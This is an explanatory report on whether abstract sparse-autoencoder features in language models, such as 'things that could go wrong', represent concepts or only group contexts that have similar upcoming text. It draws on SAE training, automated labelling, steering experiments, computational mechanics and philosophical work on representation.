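# Do abstract features in language models represent concepts or predict upcoming text?

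## What a feature is and how it gets an abstract name

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside the network between input and output. Since about 2023, they have been breaking the internal state of language models into thousands or millions of components called features. They look at the passages on which a feature is active and give it a short name. Many of these names are concrete, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Others are abstract and refer to errors in code, sadness, or potential risks and dangers.

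A feature's abstract name suggests, but does not establish, that the model has the corresponding concept and uses it. A language model learns by predicting text, so a feature named after risk may only group passages that tend to lead to similar text, such as a warning.

### From a context to a probability for every token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) describes how the largest version of GPT-2 first turns each token of the context into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers. Each of the network's 48 layers then adds something to this vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Part of what a layer adds comes from the vectors at earlier positions in the text, so the vector at the last word of a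 sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. Researchers call the numbers computed inside the network its activations.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, giving token $t$ with logit $z_t$ the probability $e^{z_t} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Raising one token's logit makes that token more likely and all the others less likely.

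Pretraining, the long first phase of training, rewards the model only for predicting the next token. At each position in a very large body of text, the training procedure looks up the probability the model gave to the actual next token and adjusts the network's weights to raise it. Concepts, truth and understanding are not part of the score. Because later positions use the vectors at earlier ones, training can also shape the activations at a given word to help predict tokens many sentences later. Developers usually follow pretraining with further training that turns the model into an assistant. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the source of several of the best-known features, went through both.

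### Directions in the activations and sparse autoencoders

A typical neuron, a single unit inside a layer, is hard to name because it is active in several unrelated kinds of text. A common explanation is that models store information as directions, which are particular mixtures of many numbers at once, and that they pack in more of these directions than the vector has numbers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from a version of this hypothesis in which the directions represent meaningful concepts, which already assumes an answer to this report's question. A more neutral usage calls any direction a feature if it is active on some inputs and not on others, and leaves open how to interpret that activity.

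The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained separately on a model's activations. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ for every feature $i$, which is zero if the feature is not active. Its second half, the decoder, holds a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ for each feature and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum, $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$, where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training minimises

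$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert\,\Big].$$

The squared term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The sum penalises activity, so that the SAE does best when it explains each vector with a handful of features; $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. (The length $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert$ stops the SAE from evading the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.)

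Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. Researchers still use SAEs. Google DeepMind (2025) released a set that includes a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails, and in 2026 members of a fellowship programme at Anthropic trained SAEs on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation.

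An SAE picks out directions that recur in the activations and help reconstruct them, whatever purpose they serve in the model. Neither part of the formula involves meaning or upcoming text, so finding a direction is not evidence that it represents a concept or that it predicts what comes next.

### How a feature gets its label

An SAE's features are numbered, and someone has to work out what to call them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a description of every neuron in GPT-2, and others later applied much the same procedure to SAE features.

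The procedure starts by collecting activating examples. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues ran about 50,000 texts through the model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. The choice of examples affects the label. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that published an open-source labelling pipeline in 2024, found that labels based only on the strongest examples were too narrow, and that examples from the whole range of activity gave better labels.

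Many pipelines then add a list of the tokens that the feature makes more likely. A feature's logit effect is the change it makes to the model's score for each possible next token. The standard estimate multiplies the output matrix by the feature's direction to get one number per token, then lists the tokens with the highest numbers. This borrows an idea from nostalgebraist, who applied GPT-2's output matrix to its middle-layer activations as though they were the final ones. This technique, the logit lens, often gives sensible early guesses at the next token. After "GPT-3, an", for example, GPT-2's middle layers yield words such as "enormous" and "massive". But nostalgebraist expected the activations to contain other information too, which no list of next tokens would reveal. The estimate for a single feature is also incomplete, because it covers only the feature's direct path to the output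 and not what later layers do with it.

From this material, a person or a language model writes a short phrase to label the feature. The material can suggest labels for what is in the text or for what comes next, as in a case on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. A labelling model received the words on which a feature was most active, such as "Importance" in *The Importance of Being Earnest* and "Kill" in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, along with the words that came right after them, the promoted tokens and the surrounding texts. Its written reasoning alternates between labels such as "famous book and movie title beginnings" and "title starting words and their continuation". It ends on "famous titles and their continuation", which covers both what is in the text and what comes next.

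The last step is to score the phrase on new text. Bills and colleagues give another model only the phrase and have it predict how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. EleutherAI uses two tests that need less compute. In detection, a model must pick out the passages that activate the feature from a mixture of activating and random ones. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the model must judge whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade how well the label matches the activating text, on a scale from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3 (the feature "cleanly identifies the activating text").

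Many labels do not score highly, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports high error rates even for the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident. A more relevant limit here is that the usual scores measure only how well a label predicts when a feature is active. OpenAI acknowledged this when it presented the work of Bills and colleagues, using the example of a neuron active on full stops. Such a neuron might prepare the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The label "active on full stops" would be accurate and earn the same score in either case.

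### Steering and ablation

Researchers can intervene on a feature as well as observe it. To steer a model, they add the feature's direction to the activations, or hold the feature at a chosen strength, and see how the output changes. To ablate a feature, they remove it from the activations and see what the model no longer does, or does less well.

Templeton and colleagues used both methods on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on faulty code, such as a misspelt variable name or a division by zero. When they gave the model a program without bugs and held this feature at a high value, the model produced an error message for a nonexistent bug. When they gave it a program with a bug and held the feature at a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output that the program would have given without the bug. In one ablation experiment, the prompt has John say that he wants to be alone,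 followed by "John feels". Two features contributed most to the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" as the next word. One is active on text about needing or wanting to be alone, and the other on text about sadness.

These experiments show that the features influence the output in ways that match their labels. They are weaker evidence of what the features are. Error messages typically follow faulty code, so a feature that merely grouped contexts by the text that tends to follow them could also produce the first result. Such a feature would not as easily explain the negative steering result, because the model predicted output specific to the program it was given.

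### A feature labelled "things that could go wrong"

Suppose an SAE finds a feature whose activating examples include a recipe that leaves a pan of hot oil unattended, an email proposing a software update on the evening before a holiday, and a forum post by someone about to lend most of their savings to a friend. Given these passages, a labelling model produces the label "things that could go wrong". In most of the passages, the next sentences contain a warning or a caveat, introduced by words like *make sure that*, *be careful* or *however*.

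The feature and its examples are illustrative, but some published features are similar. Neuronpedia lists one in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, under the label "concerns about potential negative outcomes and risks". It is active on about four tokens in ten thousand. The tokens it promotes most are forms of "too" and "might", along with the Chinese character for "too". One would expect these words in a caveat, and none of them names a danger.

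In another case, two labelling models described the same GPT-2 Small feature differently. Its labels on Neuronpedia are "phrases related to potential risks or dangers" and "phrases indicating potential consequences or outcomes". The tokens it promotes include "hazardous", "lethal" and "disastrous", which fit the label about danger, but also "habitable" and "limitless", which don't. Perhaps the feature predicts an adjective after "potentially". That would explain the whole list, though the list can't confirm it. If it is right, the label about danger describes the most common adjectives in that position rather than what the feature specifically represents.

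Labels for the same feature can also differ in how abstract they are. A feature of Google's Gemma-2-9B has three labels on Neuronpedia: "references to various types of risks and potential harm", "'risk' or 'risks'", and "risk of". The word this feature promotes most is "risk". For a feature in GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia gives both "error messages indicating that something has gone wrong" and instances of the phrase "went wrong". In each case, one label describes a kind of situation and another names a few words. A reader who saw only the first would think the feature was much more abstract than the other label suggests.

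The tokens a feature promotes do not always help to name it. A feature in layer 9 of the smaller Gemma-2-2B is labelled "statements related to risks or warnings associated with health and safety", but the promoted tokens that Neuronpedia lists, among them "argout", "AssemblyTitle" and "kilowatt", have no visible connection with that label, so it must rest on the activating examples. In other cases, only the promoted tokens help. EleutherAI describes a feature in the small model Pythia that is active on a jumble of function words and punctuation marks in which a labelling model could find no pattern. It got its name only from the tokens it promotes, "her", "she" and "herself". EleutherAI distinguishes between input features, which respond to patterns in the text so far, and output features, which have a recognisable effect on the prediction, but adds that the line between them is blurry.

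The imagined feature could be labeled as a concept or as a prediction. "Things that could go wrong" is a fair description of the hot oil, the holiday update and the loan. "A warning is coming" would be nearly as good, and the two labels would score about the same on ordinary text, since people who write about dangers so often go on to warn about them. Researchers have described features in both ways. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* explains a feature to the public as "a detector that lights up whenever the AI recognizes a specific concept". Templeton and colleagues, describing the features of an earlier and much smaller model, write of features that predict common nouns in a given context, such as biology nouns after "the" in a text about biology. The imagined feature's activating examples show danger and are followed by warnings, so they don't settle which of the two it tracks.

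## The deflationary view: a feature groups contexts with similar continuations

On the deflationary view, the feature groups the pan of hot oil, the holiday update and the loan to a friend only because similar text tends to follow them. It marks a context as one of this kind and has no further content. People explain the regularity by saying that each passage describes something that could go wrong, but a model can use the regularity without having that explanation.

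A defender of this view can accept that the feature is a real direction in the activations, that steering it can change the output, and that its label predicts its activity almost perfectly. They can also accept that the group of contexts is very abstract, because passages with no words in common can lead to the same kind of text. But they deny that these facts show that the model has a concept of danger.

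### Next token or whole continuation

"Similar text" can mean two things. In the next-token version of the view, a feature carries only information about which token is likely to come next. In the continuation version, it carries information about everything that may follow, including sentences much later in the text.

The openings "The surgeon reached for" and "The cook reached for" lead to "the" or "a" with much the same probability, so a feature that summarises only the next token should respond to them in the same way. A feature that summarises whole continuations can respond differently, because "scalpel" is more likely a word or two later in the first case and "ladle" in the second. The next-token version of the view is much easier to refute, because it fails for any feature whose activity changes while the next-token probabilities stay the same. The continuation version is hard to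 refute because almost any fact about a situation makes some later sentence more or less likely.

Both versions of the deflationary view concern the text that comes after a context, not the words the model has already read. Neuronpedia lists a feature of Llama-3.1-8B under the label "Something going wrong", and a second labelling model links the same feature to phrases such as "went wrong" and "had gone wrong". If the second label is right, the feature depends on the wording of the context, and any kind of text could follow those phrases. *a peek inside the black box part 1*, an informal study of GPT-2 Small on the forum LessWrong, similarly reports that "specialist features detect syntactic patterns rather than semantic concepts". Such findings would count against the conceptual view, but they would not support the deflationary one.

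The two are easy to confuse in practice. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, found that contexts such as "want to", "like to" and "have to" form a group that corresponds to a group of infinitive verbs. They note that such contexts can be interpreted through their own words or through the words that typically follow. They add that the second reading suits a model trained on prediction, because in such a model "contexts acquire meaning partly from what they predict". This is about as close as recent technical work comes to stating the deflationary view, though it attributes only part of a context's meaning to prediction.

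### Contexts with the same future

A branch of physics offers an exact definition of a group of contexts with the same continuations. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, study processes that produce one symbol after another and ask which pasts an observer needs to tell apart. Two pasts $c$ and $c'$ count as equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible future:

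$$c \sim c' \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(x_1 \dots x_L \mid c) = P(x_1 \dots x_L \mid c') \ \text{ for every length } L \text{ and every sequence } x_1 \dots x_L .$$

Shalizi and Crutchfield call the resulting groups causal states. "Causal" here means only that one kind of event regularly follows another. Each causal state is as large as it can be, since adding any other past would mix different futures. The definition is still used, for example in *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics* (2026), which applies it to chains of magnetic spins.

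One can also build the groups in steps by increasing $L$, the number of upcoming symbols considered. At $L = 1$, pasts belong to the same group if they give the same probabilities for the next symbol. At $L = 2$, some of these groups split because their members give different probabilities for the next two symbols, and the process continues for larger $L$. The next-token version of the deflationary view uses the groups at $L = 1$, while the continuation version uses the groups in the limit $L \to \infty$.

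Features match causal states only loosely, for two reasons. First, hardly any two passages of real text have exactly the same likely continuations, if only because names in a passage tend to come up again. The deflationary view therefore has to group passages whose continuations are similar, though the definition of a causal state requires them to be the same. Someone has to choose a measure of similarity and a cut-off, because the theory specifies neither. Second, each passage belongs to exactly one causal state, whereas many features are active on the same token. A feature can at most correspond to something that many causal states have in common, such as a high probability that a warning will follow.

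### Why training pulls such contexts together

The deflationary view also has a mechanism behind it, which follows from how the model computes its output. Write $\mathbf{h}_c$ for the model's final vector after context $c$, and $\mathbf{w}_t$ for the row of the output matrix that belongs to token $t$. The logit of $t$ is the product $\mathbf{w}_t^\top \mathbf{h}_c$. Since softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities,

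$$(\mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_{t'})^\top \mathbf{h}_c = \log \frac{p_c(t)}{p_c(t')} .$$

Suppose two contexts have identical next-token probabilities and a model predicts both correctly. The right-hand side is then the same for both, so the difference $\mathbf{h}_c - \mathbf{h}_{c'}$ must be perpendicular to every difference between two token vectors. GPT-2 has far more token vectors than a vector has dimensions, so these differences probably span the whole space. If they do, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, and the two contexts must end at the same point.

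Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, worked out where training takes the vectors when the vocabulary is small. They gave each distinct context in the training text its own list of next tokens with their frequencies, and let the context vectors move freely. Under long training the matrix of logits splits into two parts,

$$\mathbf{L} \approx \mathbf{L}^{\text{in}} + R\,\mathbf{L}^{\text{mm}}, \qquad R \to \infty .$$

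The growing part, $\mathbf{L}^{\text{mm}}$, separates the tokens that sometimes follow a context from those that never do. The fixed part, $\mathbf{L}^{\text{in}}$, sets the probabilities among the tokens that do follow. Because the growing part eventually dominates, the vectors for two contexts with the same set of possible next tokens end up pointing in the same direction, even if those tokens follow with different frequencies.

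To test this, they trained a four-layer network on simplified children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. The similarities between its context vectors matched a pattern they had computed from the text without training a model.

The result supports the deflationary view, but less than it may seem to. The analysis assumes vectors with at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens, but GPT-2's vocabulary has about 31 times as many tokens as its vectors have numbers. The analysis also lets each context vector move without regard to the words in the context, so it can't show that those words play no part in how a trained network arranges contexts.

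More importantly, the derivation and the theorem concern the final vector, which is used only to predict the next token. Vectors in earlier layers are also used at later positions, and two contexts can have very different vectors in those layers but the same final vector. The argument therefore doesn't show that contexts with the same next tokens must have similar vectors halfway through a model, where Templeton and colleagues found their features.

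### Four contexts and the word "but"

This example uses invented numbers to show how such grouping works and where it goes wrong. It assumes that only three tokens can follow each of these contexts.

| Context | "but" | "and" | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the two medicines together | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One rope holds both climbers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| The recipe is easy | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
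| The film is long | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

One measure of the distance between two contexts is half the sum of the absolute differences between their next-token probabilities, which runs from 0 (the same predictions) to 1 (no overlap). For the medicines and the film this is $\tfrac12(0 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05$. For the medicines and the rope it is $\tfrac12(0.10 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10$. The medicines are closer to the film than to the rope by this measure, although the rope involves danger and the film does not. A feature that was active whenever "but" had a probability of at least 0.4 would be active for the medicines, the rope and the film, but not for the recipe.

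The formula for the final vector gives the same order. Along the difference between the token vectors for "but" and the full stop, the value must be $\log(0.50/0.30) = 0.51$ for the medicines, 0.69 for the film, 0 for the rope and −1.39 for the recipe.

The film drops out of the group when we compare longer continuations. Suppose that after the medicines or the rope, nine in ten continuations starting with "but" contain a warning ("but she should ask a pharmacist first"), while none do after the film or the recipe ("but it never drags"). Counting "but" with a warning and "but" without one as separate continuations gives new distances between the contexts.

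| Pair | Next token only | With "but" split |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and film | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Medicines and rope | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rope and film | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Rope and recipe | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Medicines and recipe | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Film and recipe | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The film is now ten times as far from the medicines as before, while the rope's distance from them is unchanged. A feature that is active on the medicines and the rope but not on the film would therefore be evidence against the next-token version but not against the continuation version. If the feature were also active on the film, the label "things that could go wrong" would be wrong. The example can't distinguish the continuation version from the conceptual view, because the two dangerous contexts are also the two that lead to warnings.

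The measure of similarity also matters. All four contexts allow only the same three tokens, so in the idealised setting of Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, the representations of all four, including the easy recipe, would end up pointing in the same direction. The contexts would differ only in the fixed part of the logits.

### Grouping predictions by their gradients

One can look for groups of predictions in a real model without deciding in advance what the predictions have in common. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to find what they call quanta, the separate pieces of knowledge or skill that they suppose make up a model. For each context $x_i$ and its next token $y_i$, they computed the gradient $\mathbf{g}_i = \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$, which gives how much the model's error on that token changes with a small change to each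 of the weights $\theta$. They measured the angle between every pair of gradients, then used a standard clustering algorithm to group the predictions whose gradients point in similar directions. The idea is that if the model uses the same machinery for two predictions, the same weights will matter for both.

The method takes a lot of computation, so Michaud and colleagues applied it to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its token vectors. They took 10,000 tokens that the model had predicted correctly with a probability above about 0.9 and sorted them into 400 clusters. In most clusters, all the predictions were of the same token, as a deflationary reader would expect. But when they read through these clusters, they found that the predictions usually belonged together "for a coherent reason, rather than being based merely on having the same output". Other clusters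 held different tokens that followed from one rule. In one, the model continued a numbered sequence, and the right token was a different number each time.

This evidence is mixed. The method may cause part of the tendency to group by token, because the gradient starts from the error at the output, and that error is nearly the same whenever the model confidently predicts the same token. The number cluster fits the next-token version badly, because its contexts have different next tokens and share only the way of arriving at them. But the reasons were judged coherent by hand inspection. Michaud and colleagues describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable, and it assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill, which they think is unlikely. The clusters are also groups of predictions, and nobody has shown that they correspond to SAE features.

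### Distributional semantics and the octopus

The idea of characterising language by what occurs next to what is much older than language models. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues trace next-token prediction to the distributional hypothesis of the linguist Zellig Harris, who proposed in 1954 that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. Later methods tabulated which words occur in which documents, or near which other words, and compressed the tables into vectors. This work grew into a field called distributional semantics.

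Zhao and Thrampoulidis apply the approach to next-token prediction. They start from a table that records only whether each word ever follows each context, and use singular value decomposition to break it into its main patterns of variation, strongest first. In a toy language of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …", the strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. A two-layer network trained on such sentences, without being given these categories, learned the distinctions in the same order. It separated animals from plants by the twentieth pass through the data, and learned finer groups, such as things that live in water, between the fortieth and the two-hundredth. A defender of the deflationary view can take this to show that information about which words follow which contexts is enough to produce groups that people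 would name after concepts.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue for a similar view on philosophical grounds, claiming that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, which concern something outside language. They argue that text contains only the expressions, so no amount of it can teach the relation.

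Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and listens to messages between two English speakers, A and B. It is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut, but it recognizes that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails. B used to answer those with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends the same reply. When A is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

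The octopus's treatment of the catapult illustrates the deflationary view, on which a feature is a class of messages that call for the same reply. But Bender and Koller argue only that a model's internal states don't connect with anything outside text, and they leave open how those states are organised. A model could compute a variable for danger, use it to choose warnings, answer questions and plan, and still lack meaning in their sense. So one can accept their argument and reject the deflationary view of features. Their behavioural evidence is also dated, since they put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

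### Labels come from examples

One argument for the deflationary view is that a feature's label describes what a person or a model noticed in a few passages, so the abstraction may come entirely from the labeller.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that activating examples do not show how reliably a feature is active on other texts of the same kind. A feature might be active on the passage about hot oil and inactive on a dozen passages about equally dangerous kitchens, and its examples would look the same. The way labels are scored can add to the problem. EleutherAI notes that if a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" would cover every activating passage but also many on which the feature is inactive. The score that Bills and colleagues used favours such broad labels.

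However, this is an argument against trusting labels, and "a warning is coming" is also a label. If activating examples are poor evidence that a feature represents a concept, they are equally poor evidence that it groups contexts with similar continuations. Calling a pattern a "concept" also settles little. Zhao and Thrampoulidis define every pattern in their table as a concept, then report that most of them, on their own, mean nothing to a human reader.

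### Parsimony

Another argument appeals to simplicity. If groups of contexts with similar continuations explain everything the model does, there is no reason to add concepts. Shalizi and Crutchfield's work seems to give this a mathematical form. They measure the memory that a way of grouping pasts requires by

$$C = -\sum_{s} P(s)\,\log_2 P(s),$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of being in group $s$. They then prove that, of all groupings that predict the future as well as possible, the causal states need the least memory. Any finer distinction would be wasted.

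Suppose the four contexts above are equally common. Putting the medicines, the rope and the film in one group and the recipe in another takes 0.81 bits. Giving the film its own group takes 1.5 bits, and keeping all four apart takes 2. The first grouping, based on "but", is the simplest, though it puts a long film in with a dangerous prescription. The proof favours simplicity only among groupings that predict equally well, and this one predicts the later text worse, so parsimony does not support the next-token version.

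The theorem could support the continuation version, but only for a predictor that predicts optimally and uses as little memory as possible. A trained network does neither, and ordinary training does not penalize it for unnecessary distinctions. The theorem also specifies only which pasts to group, and a grouping that needs little memory may take a lot of computation to apply. A variable for danger might be the simplest way for a network to work out which group a new passage belongs to.

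Physicists in this field also don't regard causal states as a substitute for structure. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) presents as a notable result that "focusing on how to optimally predict a process leads to a notion of structure".

### What the training objective fixes

Defenders of the view find an argument about training most persuasive. Pretraining rewards only prediction, so whatever a model learns must help to predict text. This is true, but it does not follow that the model learns a summary of upcoming text, because an objective does not by itself determine how a system meets it.

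Michaud and colleagues give the example of a model that has to continue "2534 + 7261 =". Training rewards the model for predicting the right digits and doesn't specify addition as the method, but memorising every sum is very inefficient for large numbers, so the model does far better if it adds. Although this context does belong to the group of contexts that lead to "9795", saying so doesn't explain how the model works out that a new sum belongs in that group.

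Ordinary text raises the same difficulty, because long contexts almost never occur twice. Each has exactly one next token in the training data, and two contexts that mean nearly the same thing may have different ones. If training could group contexts only when they shared a next token, the data would provide very little basis for grouping them. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) tested this situation in *Structure Before Collapse* by training small networks on 800 inputs, each made up of an identification number, a shade of a colour and a variant of a shape. The only correct answer for an input with "dark red" and "small circle" was "red circle", one of eight possible answers. Under the training objective, "red circle" is no more like "red square" than like "blue star".

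Early in training, the networks nevertheless placed inputs closer together if they shared a colour or a shape. In some networks, the correlation between the actual similarities and those expected from shared attributes came close to 1. The pattern later faded. In the largest network, it was clear after 30 passes through the data but much weaker after 10,000. By then, inputs with the same answer had moved closer together, and the different answers had moved towards equal distances from one another. The pattern also appeared and then faded in two artificial languages, one with subjects, verbs and objects and the other with nested phrases.

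Both sides can cite this result. It shows that a network can group contexts by their content even when they share no next token, which the argument from the objective seemed to rule out. A defender of the deflationary view can reply that colour was useful only because it helped to predict the answer, and that with enough training the network came to group contexts by answer instead. It is uncertain how close language models get to that end state, since they are trained on most of their data about once and these networks were trained on theirs thousands of times. In these experiments, grouping by answer was also generally strongest near the output, and grouping by content could remain visible in earlier and middle layers, where researchers often look for features.

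Since contexts do not repeat, a model cannot look up what usually follows a passage about a ladder on wet tiles. It has to infer from the passage itself that a warning is likely. It might do so through thousands of separate cues, such as "wet" near "ladder" and "unattended" near "oil", each slightly changing the prediction. Or it might first work out that somebody could get hurt, and predict the warning from that. The training objective rewards both methods equally as long as they predict the same text. The deflationary view describes only the resulting group of contexts, so it does not specify which method the model uses.

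## The conceptual view: a feature is a variable the model computes and reuses

On the conceptual view, the model works out from a passage that something could go wrong and stores that result in its activations, where later computations can use it. The feature is the stored result. It resembles a variable in a computer program, which many lines of code can read, and a warning is only one of the things the model can produce from it.

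### What the view claims and what it leaves open

This view does not require believing that a model feels alarm or understands danger as people do. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses "representation" in what she calls a "fairly thin" sense, which applies to a system's components, not to the thoughts of the whole system. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that language models have representations, but takes no position on whether these amount to concepts or understanding, or on whether they represent the world or only features of text.

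The conceptual view has to claim more than that the activations carry information about danger. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age without representing it to anyone. A network's activations are a richer case because they compress regularities in the training data, and the paper calls them statistical encodings. It reserves "representation" for a state whose content affects how the system uses it. On the deflationary view, the danger feature is a statistical encoding of what tends to follow, whereas on the conceptual view the model uses it as a representation of danger.

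Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, defend a version of the conceptual view on which features serve the same function as human concepts by connecting different descriptions of the same thing. They argue against a crude deflationary view, on which models rely on superficial statistics such as how often words occur together. Their argument does not apply to the continuation version of that view, and they agree that a model learns a feature because it helps the model predict.

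### Nanda's argument from intermediate results

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained in July 2026 why he would expect a model to contain variables that it computes and reuses. His argument appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses to research at Anthropic.

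Nanda starts with the example of "(3 + 4) * 2", which current models can work out without writing down any steps. The natural method is to add first and then double, which requires the model to represent 7 internally, although 7 appears in neither the question nor the answer. If one layer computes the 7 and a later one doubles it, the residual stream must hold the 7 in between. He adopts the common hypothesis that models store such values as directions, and concludes that a model should have a kind of working memory in which directions hold intermediate results.

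An intermediate result need not correspond to a group of contexts with the same continuation. "(3 + 4) * 2 =" and "(5 + 9) * 1 =" both lead to 14, but the sums in their brackets differ. "(3 + 4) * 2 =" and "(3 + 4) * 5 =" lead to different answers, but the sum in brackets is 7 in both. A feature that was active at the equals sign whenever the bracketed sum was 7 would therefore not match the groups that the deflationary view describes. Just after the closing bracket, however, "(3 + 4)" and "(5 + 2)" call for much the same continuations, so a feature for 7 at that position would match such a group.

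Nanda's other example is the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a model continues with "basketball". At "Jordan", the model combines the current token with the previous one, "Michael", and uses the pair to look up facts about the man, including "basketball" and "Chicago". It does this before the text has mentioned sport, and "basketball" is an unlikely next word after "Jordan". The model selects the relevant fact later, at "of". In a news article about Jordan, the same fact could make mentions of basketball stadiums more likely.

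This explains why a model might store "basketball" in one consistent form. The model can derive it from many names and use it in many later computations. If each computation used a different format, the model would have to learn every pairing of name and computation separately, so it is more efficient for them all to share one direction. Nanda compares this to well-organised software, whose parts exchange information in a shared format.

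Some steps of the argument are better supported than others. If a model solves a problem in stages, the design of the network more or less guarantees that it stores the intermediate results. The idea that it stores them as directions is a hypothesis with a good deal of evidence behind it. The only argument for a shared format is that it would be efficient, and Nanda says that other arrangements are conceivable. He adds that the model may not use the shared direction if only one circuit ever reads a result, and only when one other circuit produces it. The argument therefore predicts a common variable for danger only if the model uses information about danger for several purposes. It also implies nothing about whether the model has experiences, and Nanda takes no strong view on whether this working memory resembles the workspace that some neuroscientists associate with consciousness.

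### Harding's three criteria

Nanda gives a reason to expect variables, but not a way to tell whether a given feature is one. Harding offers three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She takes these criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and regards them as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

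She also gives a test for each. To test for information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the property off the activations, and check it on new inputs. A successful probe guarantees a certain amount of mutual information between the property $Z$ and the activations $h$,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before one looks at the activations and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. To test for use, they alter the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the output gets worse. To test for misrepresentation, they take an input that the system gets wrong, move the activations towards the true value of the property, and see whether the output improves.

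Harding imagines that BERT, a 2018 language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. A system whose activations carried no information about parts of speech might also reject the sentence, but it would not be misrepresenting anything.

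These criteria cannot decide between the conceptual and deflationary views on their own. Suppose the property is "a warning will follow soon". The feature carries information about that property, the model uses the information to predict text, and the feature misrepresents whenever it is active and no warning comes. Someone who holds the deflationary view can therefore accept all three criteria and say that the feature represents an upcoming warning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the general problem of what makes a representation stand for cats rather than cat-shaped things. The answer might lie in the inputs, the outputs, the training examples or the system's other representations.

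Harding's requirement that an intervention leave other properties unchanged helps distinguish representing a concept from predicting text. To show that a model uses information about danger, researchers would have to remove that information while preserving the information that a warning is likely. If nobody can change one without changing the other, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

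### Four criteria for a concept

Harding's criteria alone do not distinguish a feature that represents danger from one that predicts a warning, so a working definition has to add to them. Here, a feature counts as a concept if it covers varied instances, has several downstream uses, can be present without being expressed, and can misrepresent the situation.

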